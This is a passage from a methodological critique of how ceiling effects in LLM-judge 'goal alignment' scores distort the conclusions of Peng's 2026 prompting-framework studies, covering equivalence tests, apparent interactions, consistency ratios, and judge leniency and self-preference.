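Wang and Li measured how much of a difference disappears when a ceiling cuts off the higher scores. They simulated tests that people take twice, with a true improvement of half a standard deviation between the two. Below the ceiling, the scores were continuous, so any loss came from the ceiling and not from coarse steps. With 100 people and the same true spread on both occasions, ordinary averages underestimated the improvement by these amounts:

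| First-test scores at the ceiling | Improvement underestimated by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 30% | 39% |

When the true standard deviation was 1.5 times as large on the second test, the underestimates rose to 44%, 61% and 72%. All of these underestimates occurred with a far smaller share of top scores than the three frameworks received.

They found a similar pattern in real data from 96 young adults who tried to remember a list of 12 words. A third of them remembered every word on one occasion, and 42% did on the next. The average raw score rose by 0.18 words (d = 0.17), which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.094). A model that allowed for the ceiling estimated an increase of 0.38 words (d = 0.26, p = 0.045). The doubling of the estimated improvement is more important than the change in significance, because both p-values are close to the usual 0.05 cutoff.

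A ceiling doesn't always ruin a test, though. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 study by the psychologist Schnall, which reported that people judged moral wrongs less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference. Schnall blamed a ceiling effect, because many participants in both groups had given the maximum rating. Another researcher then used a threshold model to simulate data with a similar ceiling and an effect as large as the original. An ordinary t-test, which compares two averages, still detected the effect 70% to 84% of the time. A researcher who blames a ceiling for a missing difference therefore needs to calculate how much the ceiling reduced the chance of detecting one.

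Even without a ceiling, researchers can also lose statistical power by analyzing ordered ratings as if the steps between them were equal. Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals, and found that every one that analyzed ordered ratings had treated them as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can hide real effects, and that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem.

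Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied the loss in human ratings of computer-generated text, the field closest to GA. They fitted threshold models to existing ratings, mostly on six-point scales, to get realistic values for the cut-points and for the variation between raters and texts. They then simulated experiments comparing two text-generating systems, with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and three or ten ratings per text. The true difference ranged from a quarter of the average distance between cut-points to the full distance. They ran 100 simulations for each combination and counted how often each type of analysis found the difference.

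The threshold model always did better than the analysis that assumed equal steps. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the other analysis with 100. Its advantage was greatest when the difference was small and the ratings were noisy, and almost vanished when there was very little noise. Howcroft and Rieser conclude that most human evaluations of generated text are too small to detect typical differences between systems.

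Šimkovic and Träuble point out that Liddell and Kruschke's simulations favor the threshold model to some extent, because the data were generated with a threshold model and the model behind a set of data will naturally fit it best. They also describe an earlier study in which ordinary regression performed well on ratings with two to ten levels, losing power mainly when the scale had seven or more levels and the ratings piled up at one end. Howcroft and Rieser varied the noise, the number of items and the size of the difference, but not how close the scores were to the top of the scale. Their finding that 50 items can serve as well as 100 therefore can't be applied directly to GA scores that are nearly all 5s.

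## What false conclusions can a saturated scale produce?

A ceiling can make prompting methods look interchangeable, weak models seem to benefit most from structure, and scores look stable across languages. Peng's 2026 papers draw all three conclusions from GA scores.

### "No significant difference"

A significance test starts by assuming that two methods are equally good. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, so a small p-value counts against the assumption. A large p-value doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the same data may fit a sizable difference just as well. For example, a coin that lands heads six times out of ten may be fair, but a coin biased to land heads 70% of the time also gives that result in about one in five sets of ten flips.

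In the second 5W3H study, Peng compared prompts filled in by hand with prompts that DeepSeek-V3 had expanded from a single sentence. GA didn't differ significantly between the two in any of the three languages. Peng calls this the central finding and concludes that a user who writes one sentence and lets software expand it does about as well as an expert who fills in all eight fields. In the later theory paper, Peng writes that AI-expanded specifications "match" human-authored ones.

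The last column below gives approximate 90% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Each interval is the range of true differences that the data don't rule out. The calculation assumes that the two sets of 180 outputs are independent, although both came from the same tasks.

| Language | Manual 5W3H | AI-expanded 5W3H | AI-expanded minus manual | 90% interval |
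|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.606 | 4.494 | −0.111 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| English | 4.228 | 4.233 | 0.006 | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| Japanese | 4.439 | 4.389 | −0.050 | −0.20 to 0.10 |

In Chinese, manual prompts scored 0.261 higher than plain requests. The interval is consistent with AI-expanded prompts having almost none of that advantage.

The choice of test also matters. Peng used the Mann-Whitney test, which depends on how often an output of one kind outscores an output of the other, but not on the size of the difference. Manual prompts in Chinese produced 114 scores of 5, 61 of 4 and 5 of 3. For the AI-expanded prompts, one set of scores that reproduces the published average, standard deviation and p-value (0.812) is 118 scores of 5, 41 of 4, 13 of 3 and 8 of 2. With those scores, the AI-expanded output would score higher in 7,993 of the 32,400 possible pairings, the manual one would score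 higher in 8,389, and the rest would be ties. Those counts are nearly even, but the AI-expanded prompts would have produced 21 outputs with a score of 3 or lower, compared with 5 for the manual prompts.

The overall averages also hide larger gaps in opposite directions. AI-expanded prompts scored lower than manual ones on Chinese business tasks (3.967 versus 4.500 on average) but higher on Chinese travel tasks (4.883 versus 4.533). Peng acknowledges that using DeepSeek-V3 as the expander, test model and judge may have favored the AI-expanded prompts.

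This mistake is general and was not caused by saturation here, since most of these averages were well below the top of the scale. Statisticians have a standard remedy for it, but the remedy can also fail near a ceiling.

### A test that could hardly fail

The remedy is an equivalence test, usually done as two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher first chooses a margin, below which a difference would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out the first method being worse by at least that margin, and the other checks whether they rule out its being better by as much. If the data rule out both, the researcher may call the methods equivalent. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies less than the margin from zero in either direction.

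TOST puts the burden of proof on the claim that two methods are equivalent. A small, noisy study has a wide confidence interval and so fails TOST, even though an ordinary significance test would find "no significant difference". With a margin of 0.2, the comparison of manual and AI-expanded prompts would pass in English, barely pass in Japanese and fail in Chinese.

In the three-framework experiment, Peng used TOST to test for equivalence, with a margin of 0.2 points and with outputs paired by task, model and language. All three pairs of frameworks met the criterion for equivalence, each with p < 0.001.

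All three averages were above 4.9, and any two averages above 4.8 must differ by less than 0.2 because neither can exceed 5. The equivalence test could have failed only if the estimated difference were very imprecise, and 540 pairs of nearly identical scores give a precise estimate. AI-expanded 5W3H lost 38 points, about four times as many as RISEN's 9. If every output below 5 got a 4, it could have lost about 100 points, eleven times as many as RISEN, and still have passed. The tiny p-values are strong evidence that the averages differ by less than 0.2, but the ceiling had almost guaranteed that result.

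A stricter margin leads to a different conclusion. The intervals below are calculated from the lost points, assuming that every output below 5 got a 4, no task lost points under both methods, and the outputs are independent.

| Pair | Difference | 90% interval | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5W3H minus CO-STAR | −0.048 | −0.069 to −0.027 | Pass | Fail |
| 5W3H minus RISEN | −0.054 | −0.074 to −0.033 | Pass | Fail |
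| CO-STAR minus RISEN | −0.006 | −0.020 to 0.008 | Pass | Pass |

The first two intervals also exclude zero, so an ordinary significance test would show that 5W3H did significantly worse than both competing methods. This is consistent with equivalence, since a real difference can still fall inside the margin. The intervals are probably too narrow because the outputs aren't fully independent. Even so, whether these data show equivalence or worse performance depends mainly on the margin.

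### What would justify a margin?

Peng gives no reason for choosing 0.2. At that value, one output in five could drop from a 5 to a 4 without the change counting as a difference. A company that generates 1,000 reports would have to treat 200 additional imperfect reports as negligible. Some companies might, but the choice of 0.2 needs to be justified.

The margin is also hard to reconcile with Peng's other claims. AI-expanded 5W3H raised GPT-4o's average by 0.178 over plain requests, and Peng counts that as a gain from structure. If that difference is worth reporting, a difference of the same size between two frameworks can't be too small to matter.

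A fixed margin also allows larger differences in quality as scores rise. In the threshold model, with the cut-points used earlier, 0.2 points in the middle of the scale corresponds to about a fifth of a standard deviation of latent quality. Near the top, a method can improve by two standard deviations, from a latent mean of 2.5 to 4.5, and gain only 0.182 points, which is still within a 0.2-point margin.

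Šimkovic and Träuble simulated this failure. They generated ratings for two groups of 50 from a threshold model, kept the latent difference between the groups constant, and moved both groups toward the end of the scale. The gap in average ratings shrank toward zero, its confidence interval narrowed, and TOST came to support equivalence. They call this the worst kind of error because the method gives stronger support to the wrong conclusion as the ceiling effect grows. A Bayesian t-test, which researchers sometimes choose because it can support a hypothesis of no difference, made the same error.

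At the extremes of that simulation, more than 90% of the ratings were at the end of the scale, and Šimkovic and Träuble remark that an investigator should notice a ceiling or floor that strong. In Peng's experiment, all three frameworks received the top score more than 90% of the time. Peng warns about the ceiling in the discussion but writes in the results section that TOST "confirms statistical equivalence", and a reader who stops there would draw the wrong conclusion.

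Šimkovic and Träuble found no simple rules in the literature for setting margins. For GA, a researcher could base the margin on how many extra imperfect outputs a user would tolerate, and fix that number before looking at any scores. If the number is 20 per 1,000 and nearly all imperfect outputs get a 4, the margin is about 0.02.

### Do weaker models gain more from structure?

An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a prompting method helps some models more than others. Peng reports that AI-expanded 5W3H raised Gemini's average by 1.006 points over plain requests but Claude's by only 0.217. Peng calls this weak-model compensation. On this account, a strong model can infer details that a brief request omits, while a weaker model needs those details stated.

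Claude's average could rise by at most 0.222, though, because its outputs from plain requests already averaged 4.778. Even if all of Claude's AI-expanded outputs had scored a 5, Gemini's gain would still have been 4.5 times as large as Claude's, which is close to the ratio of 4.6 that Peng reports.

Counting lost points makes the comparison clearer. Each cell below shows the points lost with plain requests, then with AI-expanded 5W3H. Each figure covers 60 outputs.

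| Language | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18 → 0 | 23 → 2 | 77 → 0 |
| English | 21 → 0 | 36 → 4 | 33 → 2 |
| Japanese | 1 → 1 | 3 → 24 | 78 → 5 |
| Total | 40 → 1 | 62 → 30 | 188 → 7 |
| Share of headroom gained | 98% | 52% | 96% |

Claude recovered 39 of its 40 lost points and Gemini 181 of its 188, which are almost the same share of the points available to each. GPT-4o, whose baseline is between theirs, gained the smallest share because of its Japanese outputs. It also gained the fewest points per output, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of weaker models gaining more.

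Peng found that the gains differed significantly between models (p < 0.001). The differences in points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a ceiling would also produce such differences.

Peng thinks structured prompts compensate for a weaker model's lower capability, but concedes that a ceiling effect could also explain the scores and that a five-point scale can't fully separate the two explanations. Peng first argues that structure must have closed a capability gap, because Gemini averaged 4.961 and Claude 4.994 when both received 5W3H prompts. But any two models that do well will appear to converge near a ceiling, and Gemini still lost seven points in total while Claude lost one.

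Peng also argues that the pattern holds in all three languages, but it doesn't hold in English, where GPT-4o gained 0.533 and Gemini 0.517. GPT-4o also had slightly more headroom there, with a baseline of 4.400 against Gemini's 4.450. If that lower baseline makes GPT-4o the weaker model in English, then weakness and headroom are the same thing, and the data can't be used to separate their effects. Even a consistent pattern across languages would be poor evidence against a ceiling, because the judge used the same five-point scale in every language.

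The label "weak" is also somewhat circular. Peng ranks the models by their scores on plain requests, then subtracts those same scores to calculate the gains. A model with a low baseline therefore counts as weak and has the most room to improve. A ranking based on a separate test of ability would avoid this.

The theory paper doesn't mention these doubts or the ceiling. In it, Peng says that models with lower baseline capacity benefit more from structure and presents this as consistent with the theory's predictions. Peng also attributes the effect to the second 5W3H study, although the gains for Claude and Gemini come from the three-framework experiment.

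### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Suppose structure improves two models' outputs by the same amount, one standard deviation of latent quality. In the earlier threshold model, a weak model that starts at a latent mean of 1.0 would rise from 3.927 to 4.618, a gain of 0.691. A strong model that starts at 2.5 would rise from 4.817 to 4.976, a gain of 0.159. The weak model appears to benefit more than four times as much, even though the latent improvements are identical.

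Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the measured probability of a response is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, so the researcher has to specify how the two are related. Conclusions about interactions are especially sensitive to that relationship. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, describe some interactions as removable, meaning that they appear or disappear depending on how one scales the outcome. Their examples include bounded scales with ceilings.

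Whether an interaction is removable depends on the order of the averages. From lowest to highest, the relevant ones for Gemini and Claude are:

| Model and prompt | Average GA |
|---|---|
| Gemini, plain request | 3.956 |
| Claude, plain request | 4.778 |
| Gemini, AI-expanded 5W3H | 4.961 |
| Claude, AI-expanded 5W3H | 4.994 |

The two gains overlap on the scale, but neither contains the other. Stretching the top of the scale until the step from 4.961 to 4.994 is as large as the step from 3.956 to 4.778 would make the gains equal, and stretching it further would make Claude's gain larger. Such a stretch would be extreme, but GA doesn't measure how much better one 5 is than another, so GA scores can't rule it out.

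With the cut-points from the worked example, the actual averages would correspond to latent gains of about 2.3 standard deviations for Gemini and 1.7 for Claude. The ratio of Gemini's gain to Claude's then falls from 4.6 to about 1.4. Claude's figure is very unreliable because it depends on a single lost point. If that output had received a 5, the latent model would set no upper limit on Claude's gain.

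Gemini's gain in average score is larger than GPT-4o's however the scale is stretched or squeezed, as long as the order stays the same, because GPT-4o's rise from 4.656 to 4.833 lies entirely within Gemini's rise from 3.956 to 4.961. This is the best evidence in the experiment that structure helped one model more than another, but it depends heavily on GPT-4o's poor results in Japanese. Without the Japanese outputs, GPT-4o lost six points with AI-expanded prompts and Gemini lost two, over 120 outputs each. That is too few to be confident about which model did better.

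*Buy three but get only two* claims that when a comparison has two factors with two levels each, the smallest of the three effects (two main effects and an interaction) is always uninterpretable. For Claude and Gemini, the average effect of the prompt is 0.611 points, the average difference between the models is 0.428, and the interaction, scaled comparably, is 0.395. The interaction is the smallest, so it could come from two main effects and a scale that compresses differences near the top. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the interaction is 0.414 and the difference between the models is only 0.286, so the rule does not exclude the interaction.

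Ceilings don't routinely create false interactions, however. When Šimkovic and Träuble simulated two main effects without an interaction, the tests found none in most cases. A stronger floor effect, the mirror image of a ceiling, mostly made real interactions harder to detect. But the simulations used only 25 observations per group, while Peng had 180 for each model and prompt. With more data, a test can also detect an interaction that exists only in the scores.

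### A 24-fold gain in consistency

Peng also reports that structured prompts reduce the spread of scores across languages "by up to 24×", and suggests that this may be the most practically significant finding. The calculation uses nine averages for each prompting method, one for each combination of model and language. Their standard deviation is 0.470 for plain requests, 0.020 for CO-STAR and 0.019 for RISEN. Peng concludes that structure makes goal alignment nearly independent of the language the user writes in.

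For both frameworks, all nine averages lie between 4.95 and 5.00. Nine numbers in that range can't have a standard deviation above about 0.026. Any method with averages that high would therefore have shown at least an 18-fold reduction in standard deviation from 0.470, whatever its effect on differences between languages. The small spread adds almost no information beyond the fact that every average is close to 5.

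The size of the ratio also means little, because ratios of this kind grow without limit as scores approach the ceiling. For Claude alone, CO-STAR averaged exactly 5 in all three languages, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite. Peng's abstract also describes a reduction in variance, but the ratio compares standard deviations. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so CO-STAR's reduction in variance would be about 550-fold.

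The baseline of 0.470 isn't purely a measure of language, either, because it includes the differences between the three models. Peng's separate figures for each model avoid this:

| Standard deviation across languages | Plain request | AI-expanded 5W3H | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4o | 0.277 | 0.203 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini | 0.428 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

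The spread still falls sharply in most cells, so mixing in the models didn't cause the reduction. The ceiling is the more serious problem, because the spread fell by only about a quarter in the one cell where the averages weren't all close to 5 (GPT-4o with 5W3H).

Lost points can even suggest that AI-expanded 5W3H is less consistent across languages than plain requests. Across the three models, plain requests lost 118 points in Chinese, 90 in English and 82 in Japanese, while AI-expanded 5W3H lost 2, 6 and 30. 5W3H did far better in every language, but it lost 15 times as many points in Japanese as in Chinese, whereas plain requests lost only 1.4 times as many in Chinese as in Japanese. Which method is more consistent depends on whether absolute or relative differences matter more, and using the standard deviation of average scores implicitly chooses absolute differences.

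Peng supports the claim with Levene's test, which checks whether groups of scores have the same variance. For CO-STAR and RISEN, the variances in the three languages didn't differ significantly (p = 0.845 and 0.259), so Peng treats them as homogeneous, which repeats the mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof of equality. By the same reasoning, the plain requests would also be homogeneous, since their p-value was 0.075. The test also compares how much scores vary from task to task within each language, so it can't show whether the languages have the same average.

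In the second 5W3H study, Peng measured how much the composite score, an average of five quality ratings, varied between models. In Chinese, plain requests averaged 4.838 with a spread of only 0.160, while the three kinds of 5W3H prompt had spreads from 0.452 to 0.743. Peng called the apparent consistency of plain requests spurious because uniformly high scores produce low variance. When structured prompts received uniformly high scores in the next experiment, Peng took the low variance as evidence of robustness, although the earlier interpretation was better.

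### False alarms and reversed rankings

Ceilings usually shrink differences, but they can also produce statistically significant effects where none exist. In *Type I Error Inflation in the Presence of a Ceiling Effect*, Austin and Brunner (2003) simulated studies that used a capped variable as a control, a factor whose influence is removed before another is tested. The variable they tested was unrelated to the outcome. The tests should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but in large samples they did so almost 100% of the time.

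For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether users prefer longer reports and uses GA to control for quality. Users actually care only about quality, but the longer reports have an average latent quality of 95 out of 100, against 85 for the short ones. If both kinds get a 5, GA can't account for the difference in quality, and length will appear to explain the users' greater satisfaction. Adding more reports would only make this wrong answer seem more certain. Brunner and Austin (2009) found in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression when independent variables are measured with error* that random errors in a control cause similar trouble, so a judge's inconsistency could add to the problem. Austin and Brunner explored statistical solutions, but they mainly recommended building scales without ceilings.

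Their result doesn't apply directly to Peng's comparisons, where GA is the outcome and not a control. In those comparisons, differences in spread can lead to false conclusions. Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that two groups with the same underlying mean can have very different average ratings, and that a group with a higher underlying mean than another can even have a lower average rating.

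The threshold model produces such a reversal near the top of the GA scale:

| Method | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Expected GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.75 | 4.977 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.50 | 4.882 |

Method B's typical output is better than Method A's, but its quality varies twice as much. More of its outputs fall below the cut-point for a 5 and lose points, while its best outputs can't score higher than 5 to make up for them. A researcher who compared averages would conclude that Method A is better, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more secure.

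How often this happens is uncertain. Šimkovic and Träuble question whether groups with equal latent means but different spreads are realistic, and cite researchers who had never seen a treatment change the spread without changing the mean at all. But a reversal doesn't require equal means, and prompting methods do differ in spread. In Peng's second study, scores for AI-expanded prompts in Chinese had a standard deviation of 0.815, compared with 0.544 for manual ones.

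A user who needs every report to be usable might also reasonably prefer Method A, since they may care more about avoiding failures than about the quality of a typical report. The average GA score partly reflects that preference, but it is misleading when a researcher presents it as a measure of average quality. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* demonstrates the same false alarms, misses and reversals for interactions, and warns that analyzing the ratings as ordinary numbers cannot reliably reveal when these errors have occurred.

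## Why do so many outputs receive the top score?

In Peng's three-framework experiment, at least 93% of the outputs from each framework scored 5. The outputs may have been that good. But the tasks may also have been too easy, the rubric may require too little for a 5, the judge may be lenient, or the judge may have too little information about what the user wanted to identify faults. Several of these can be true at once, and they need different remedies. For example, a stricter judge won't help much if it lacks that information.

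### The outputs may deserve it

Human experts sometimes give nearly everything a 5 too. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 news summaries written by 16 automatic systems. Three experts rated each summary's fluency from 1 to 5, and the median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Most of these systems could write a well-formed sentence, so the experts had little reason to give a lower score.

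To find out whether high scores reflect good outputs or an insensitive judge, a researcher can give the same judge some worse outputs. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, did this after their judges gave very high scores to human-written reference texts. Three of the judges also rated real outputs from AI systems. The table gives averages and standard deviations (SD) for translation and summarization together:

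| Judge | Average, human-written references | Average, AI outputs | SD, human-written references | SD, AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

The judges used the lower scores when the texts gave them reason to.

DeepSeek-V3 passes a rough version of this check. In the three-framework experiment, it gave Gemini's English outputs from raw 5W3H data an average score of 2.683, so it doesn't award 5s automatically. But this shows only that it can detect outputs that go badly wrong, and comparing CO-STAR with RISEN requires a judge that can distinguish a good report from an excellent one.

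### Easy tasks

One of the 60 tasks was to write a Tokyo travel guide. Most people who ask for one want popular sights, a rough itinerary and practical tips, so a model can do well without further instructions. In Peng's second 5W3H study, the 60 outputs from plain English travel requests averaged 4.983, just one point short of a perfect total, so no prompting method could have shown a meaningful improvement on those tasks.

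Peng's later study, which removed one part of a 5W3H prompt at a time, shows why travel outputs easily score high. The judge compared each output with the full prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Outputs from the incomplete prompts still scored at least 0.7 in 51% of travel cases, compared with 23% for business and 21% for technical writing. When the "where" part was removed, 85% of travel outputs scored that high, although two language models rated its content as predictable for only 10% of the travel tasks. Peng attributes this to many plausible defaults earning at least partial credit.

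If easy tasks caused the saturation, the top-score share should fall on the harder ones. The points that plain requests lost provide a rough measure of difficulty. Each figure below covers 180 outputs and comes from the published averages:

| Domain | Plain request | AI-expanded 5W3H | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 70 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Business | 137 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Technical | 83 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

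Business tasks were the hardest for plain requests, but CO-STAR lost only one point on them. AI-expanded 5W3H lost 33 points on business and technical tasks, more than on travel, but 24 of them came from GPT-4o in Japanese. The travel tasks therefore can't explain the frameworks' high scores. All 60 tasks may still have been easy for a model with detailed instructions. A market analysis that is hard to get right from a one-line prompt may be routine once the prompt names the audience and the method.

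### A low bar for a 5

To score a 5 on the GA rubric, an output only has to fit the user's needs and be ready to use. Stricter wording can lower scores considerably. Haldar and colleagues had two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the same news summaries. Their rubric allowed a 5 for fluency only if the text had no grammatical errors, formatting problems or unnatural phrasing, and the models gave lower scores than the experts did.

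The stricter scores were not more accurate. The models' agreement with the experts was below chance, at −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One likely reason is that all the summaries were in lower case, which the rubric lists as a formatting problem but which evidently didn't bother the experts much.

A researcher can test whether a 5 is too easy to get by making its description stricter and having the same judge score the same outputs again. For a market report, a 5 might now require addressing the main objections to the report's recommendation. If many 5s become 4s, either the old rubric gave outputs of different quality the same score, or the new one lowers scores for something that doesn't matter, such as the use of lowercase. To tell which, the researcher can ask people whether they prefer the outputs that kept their 5 to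 those that lost it.

Rewording the prompt may also shift the scores without changing the ranking much. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of AI solutions to research-level mathematics problems, tried two alternative prompts with two judges and found correlations above 0.9 between the rankings from different prompts. However, those judges already used most of the scale, so there were fewer ties for a new prompt to break.

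### A lenient judge

A judge is lenient if it gives higher scores than the rubric justifies. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured this for search results. They used two public collections from 2019 and 2020, in which people had rated how well text passages answered search queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Four small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then rated the same passages:

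| Model | Rated too high (2019, 2020) | Rated too low (2019, 2020) | Average excess in points (2019, 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62%, 67% | 8%, 5% | 0.74, 0.90 |
| Llama | 50%, 51% | 12%, 8% | 0.56, 0.69 |
| Mistral | 54%, 55% | 10%, 7% | 0.56, 0.65 |
| Qwen | 47%, 45% | 10%, 7% | 0.46, 0.52 |

Random mistakes would not skew so heavily toward high ratings. When the models could choose only between "relevant" and "not relevant", they rated 19% to 45% of passages too high. In that test, their confidence averaged over 95% even when they were wrong, so it did not help identify the errors.

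However, when people considered a passage irrelevant, the models rarely gave it the top score and more often called it slightly or moderately relevant. If GA judges behave similarly, leniency would turn 4s into 5s more often than it would give useless reports a 5. That would be enough to hide a difference between two good prompting methods. The percentages may not apply to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model doing a different task.

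Other studies have found judges that recognize success well but often miss failure. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, and such errors made up two-thirds of the total.

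Not all judges are lenient. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more lenient than human experts, but GPT-5.4 was very slightly stricter. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models avoided both ends of the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), the share of maximum scores that a single judge gave on one scale ranged from 14.3% to 38.7%, depending on the language of the evaluation.

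The simplest check for leniency is to have another judge score the same outputs. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* compared judges on the same set of solutions. Two Qwen3 models gave most of the solutions close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale, so the saturation there came from the choice of judge.

This comparison requires average scores as well as correlations. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 language models marked essays from a Brazilian school examination on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their severity differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. If a judge added 100 points to every essay's score, its correlation would not change. The stricter judge is not necessarily right, as the lower-case summaries show.

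### When DeepSeek rated DeepSeek

In the first 5W3H study, DeepSeek-V3 was both the judge and one of the three models under test. These are the average GA scores it gave:

| Model that wrote the output | Plain prompt | Raw 5W3H | 5W3H in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.933 | 4.917 | 5.000 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.150 | 3.667 | 4.483 |
| Kimi | 3.950 | 3.700 | 4.333 |

Peng concludes that DeepSeek-V3 favored its own outputs, a bias known as self-preference, and that this bias masked the advantage of structured prompts. Excluding those outputs raised the measured effect of 5W3H prose over plain prompts from d = 0.374 to d = 0.501.

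The increase would have happened even if DeepSeek-V3 deserved every point, so it isn't evidence of bias. The model's plain-prompt outputs averaged only 0.067 points below the maximum, so 5W3H could add no more than that. The other two models gained 0.358 on average. Including any model with near-perfect plain-prompt scores would have reduced the measured effect.

Showing self-preference requires a separate measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" judgment from the score that a judge gives its own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a stricter control for comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the worse of two. They replace that answer with an equally bad one from another model and measure how often the judge still prefers it. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad on a hard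 question will choose the bad answer about equally often whether it or another model wrote it, so only the excess for its own answers counts as self-preference. When they re-ran four earlier experiments with this control, such uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

Some self-preference seems to be real. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with those of medical specialists. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traced an apparent preference to real differences in quality and to two judges that gave inflated scores. DeepSeek-V3 could resemble either case. To find out which, Peng could have a judge from another company rate all 540 outputs, then compare DeepSeek-V3's scores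 for its own outputs with its scores for Qwen-Max and Kimi outputs that the other judge rated equally good.

In the three-framework experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rated only other companies' models, and the frameworks still averaged above 4.9. A preference for its own outputs therefore can't explain the high scores, but leniency might. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, found almost no self-preference. Leaving out judges from the same family as the tested model changed that model's score by at most 0.006. Yet, excluding one model's responses, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw.

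### A judge that doesn't know what the user wanted

Suppose someone who asks for a Tokyo guide is planning a five-day trip in April with a parent who can't climb stairs. A guide full of hilltop temples might be excellent for most visitors but useless to this person. A judge given only the prompt "Write a Tokyo travel guide" has no reason to score that guide below 5.

Writing those needs down before anyone builds a prompt would give the judge a gold intent. Without one, the judge and the model that writes the guide both have to infer the needs. If both wrongly infer that the tourist is healthy, the output can still get a 5. This might also help explain why DeepSeek-V3 gives high scores to its own answers to plain prompts, since a model may well make the same inference as judge that it made as writer.

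Peng's account of the three-framework experiment does not specify whether the judge saw only the original task or also the fuller prompts. If the judge saw only the one-line task, a 5 means little more than that the output was a sensible response to it. If the judge also saw the full prompt, it could check the output against the prompt's details, but those details differed between frameworks.

The judge's comments on GPT-4o's Japanese outputs slightly favor the second reading, because they mention missing figures and visual elements that the prompts requested. But a judge might expect figures in a business report anyway.

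The judge also read only the first 8,000 characters of each output. That is roughly 1,300 words of English, and the tasks typically called for 500 to 3,000. The judge would have missed more than half of a 3,000-word English report, including any faults in its conclusion. Chinese takes fewer characters to say the same thing, so the cutoff probably excluded less of the Chinese outputs.

A researcher could test whether missing information caused the high scores by giving the judge a gold intent and the complete outputs, then having it score them again. Everyone writing prompts for the comparison would have to work from the same gold intent. A completed 5W3H prompt couldn't serve as the gold intent, because CO-STAR would lose points for leaving out details that only 5W3H asks for.

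Peng used full 5W3H prompts as the reference in the later study, where every prompt was a version of 5W3H. The judge first scored each output for goal alignment, then compared it with the full prompt in a separate step. One technical output got a 5 for goal alignment even though the comparison showed it had missed the intended audience entirely.

### Perfect scores for obeying no constraints

In the first study, plain prompts earned perfect scores for constraint adherence only because they contained no constraints. An output can't violate constraints that the prompt doesn't contain, so even a reply unrelated to the request would deserve a 5 on this measure.

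Peng identified this problem and warned that it inflates the composite score, on which plain prompts beat 5W3H in prose by 0.311. Peng says that removing the empty constraint adherence score reduces this gap "substantially", but plain prompts still lead by 0.256 on the average of the other four ratings.

Counting the constraints in each prompt before scoring makes the problem easy to detect. If a prompt has none, the judge should record "not applicable" instead of a 5. Better still, the judge can check every output against the same list of constraints, taken from the gold intent. GA is less vulnerable because even a one-line request has a purpose that an output can miss. But if the judge scores outputs against their own prompts, a prompt that asks for less gives it fewer reasons to take off points.

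### Planting a defect

A more general check is to damage an output that scored 5 and have the judge rate it again in a separate call. For example, a researcher could rewrite a report meant for executives so that it addresses schoolchildren, or delete its recommendation. If the score stays at 5, the judge's GA scores don't reflect that defect.

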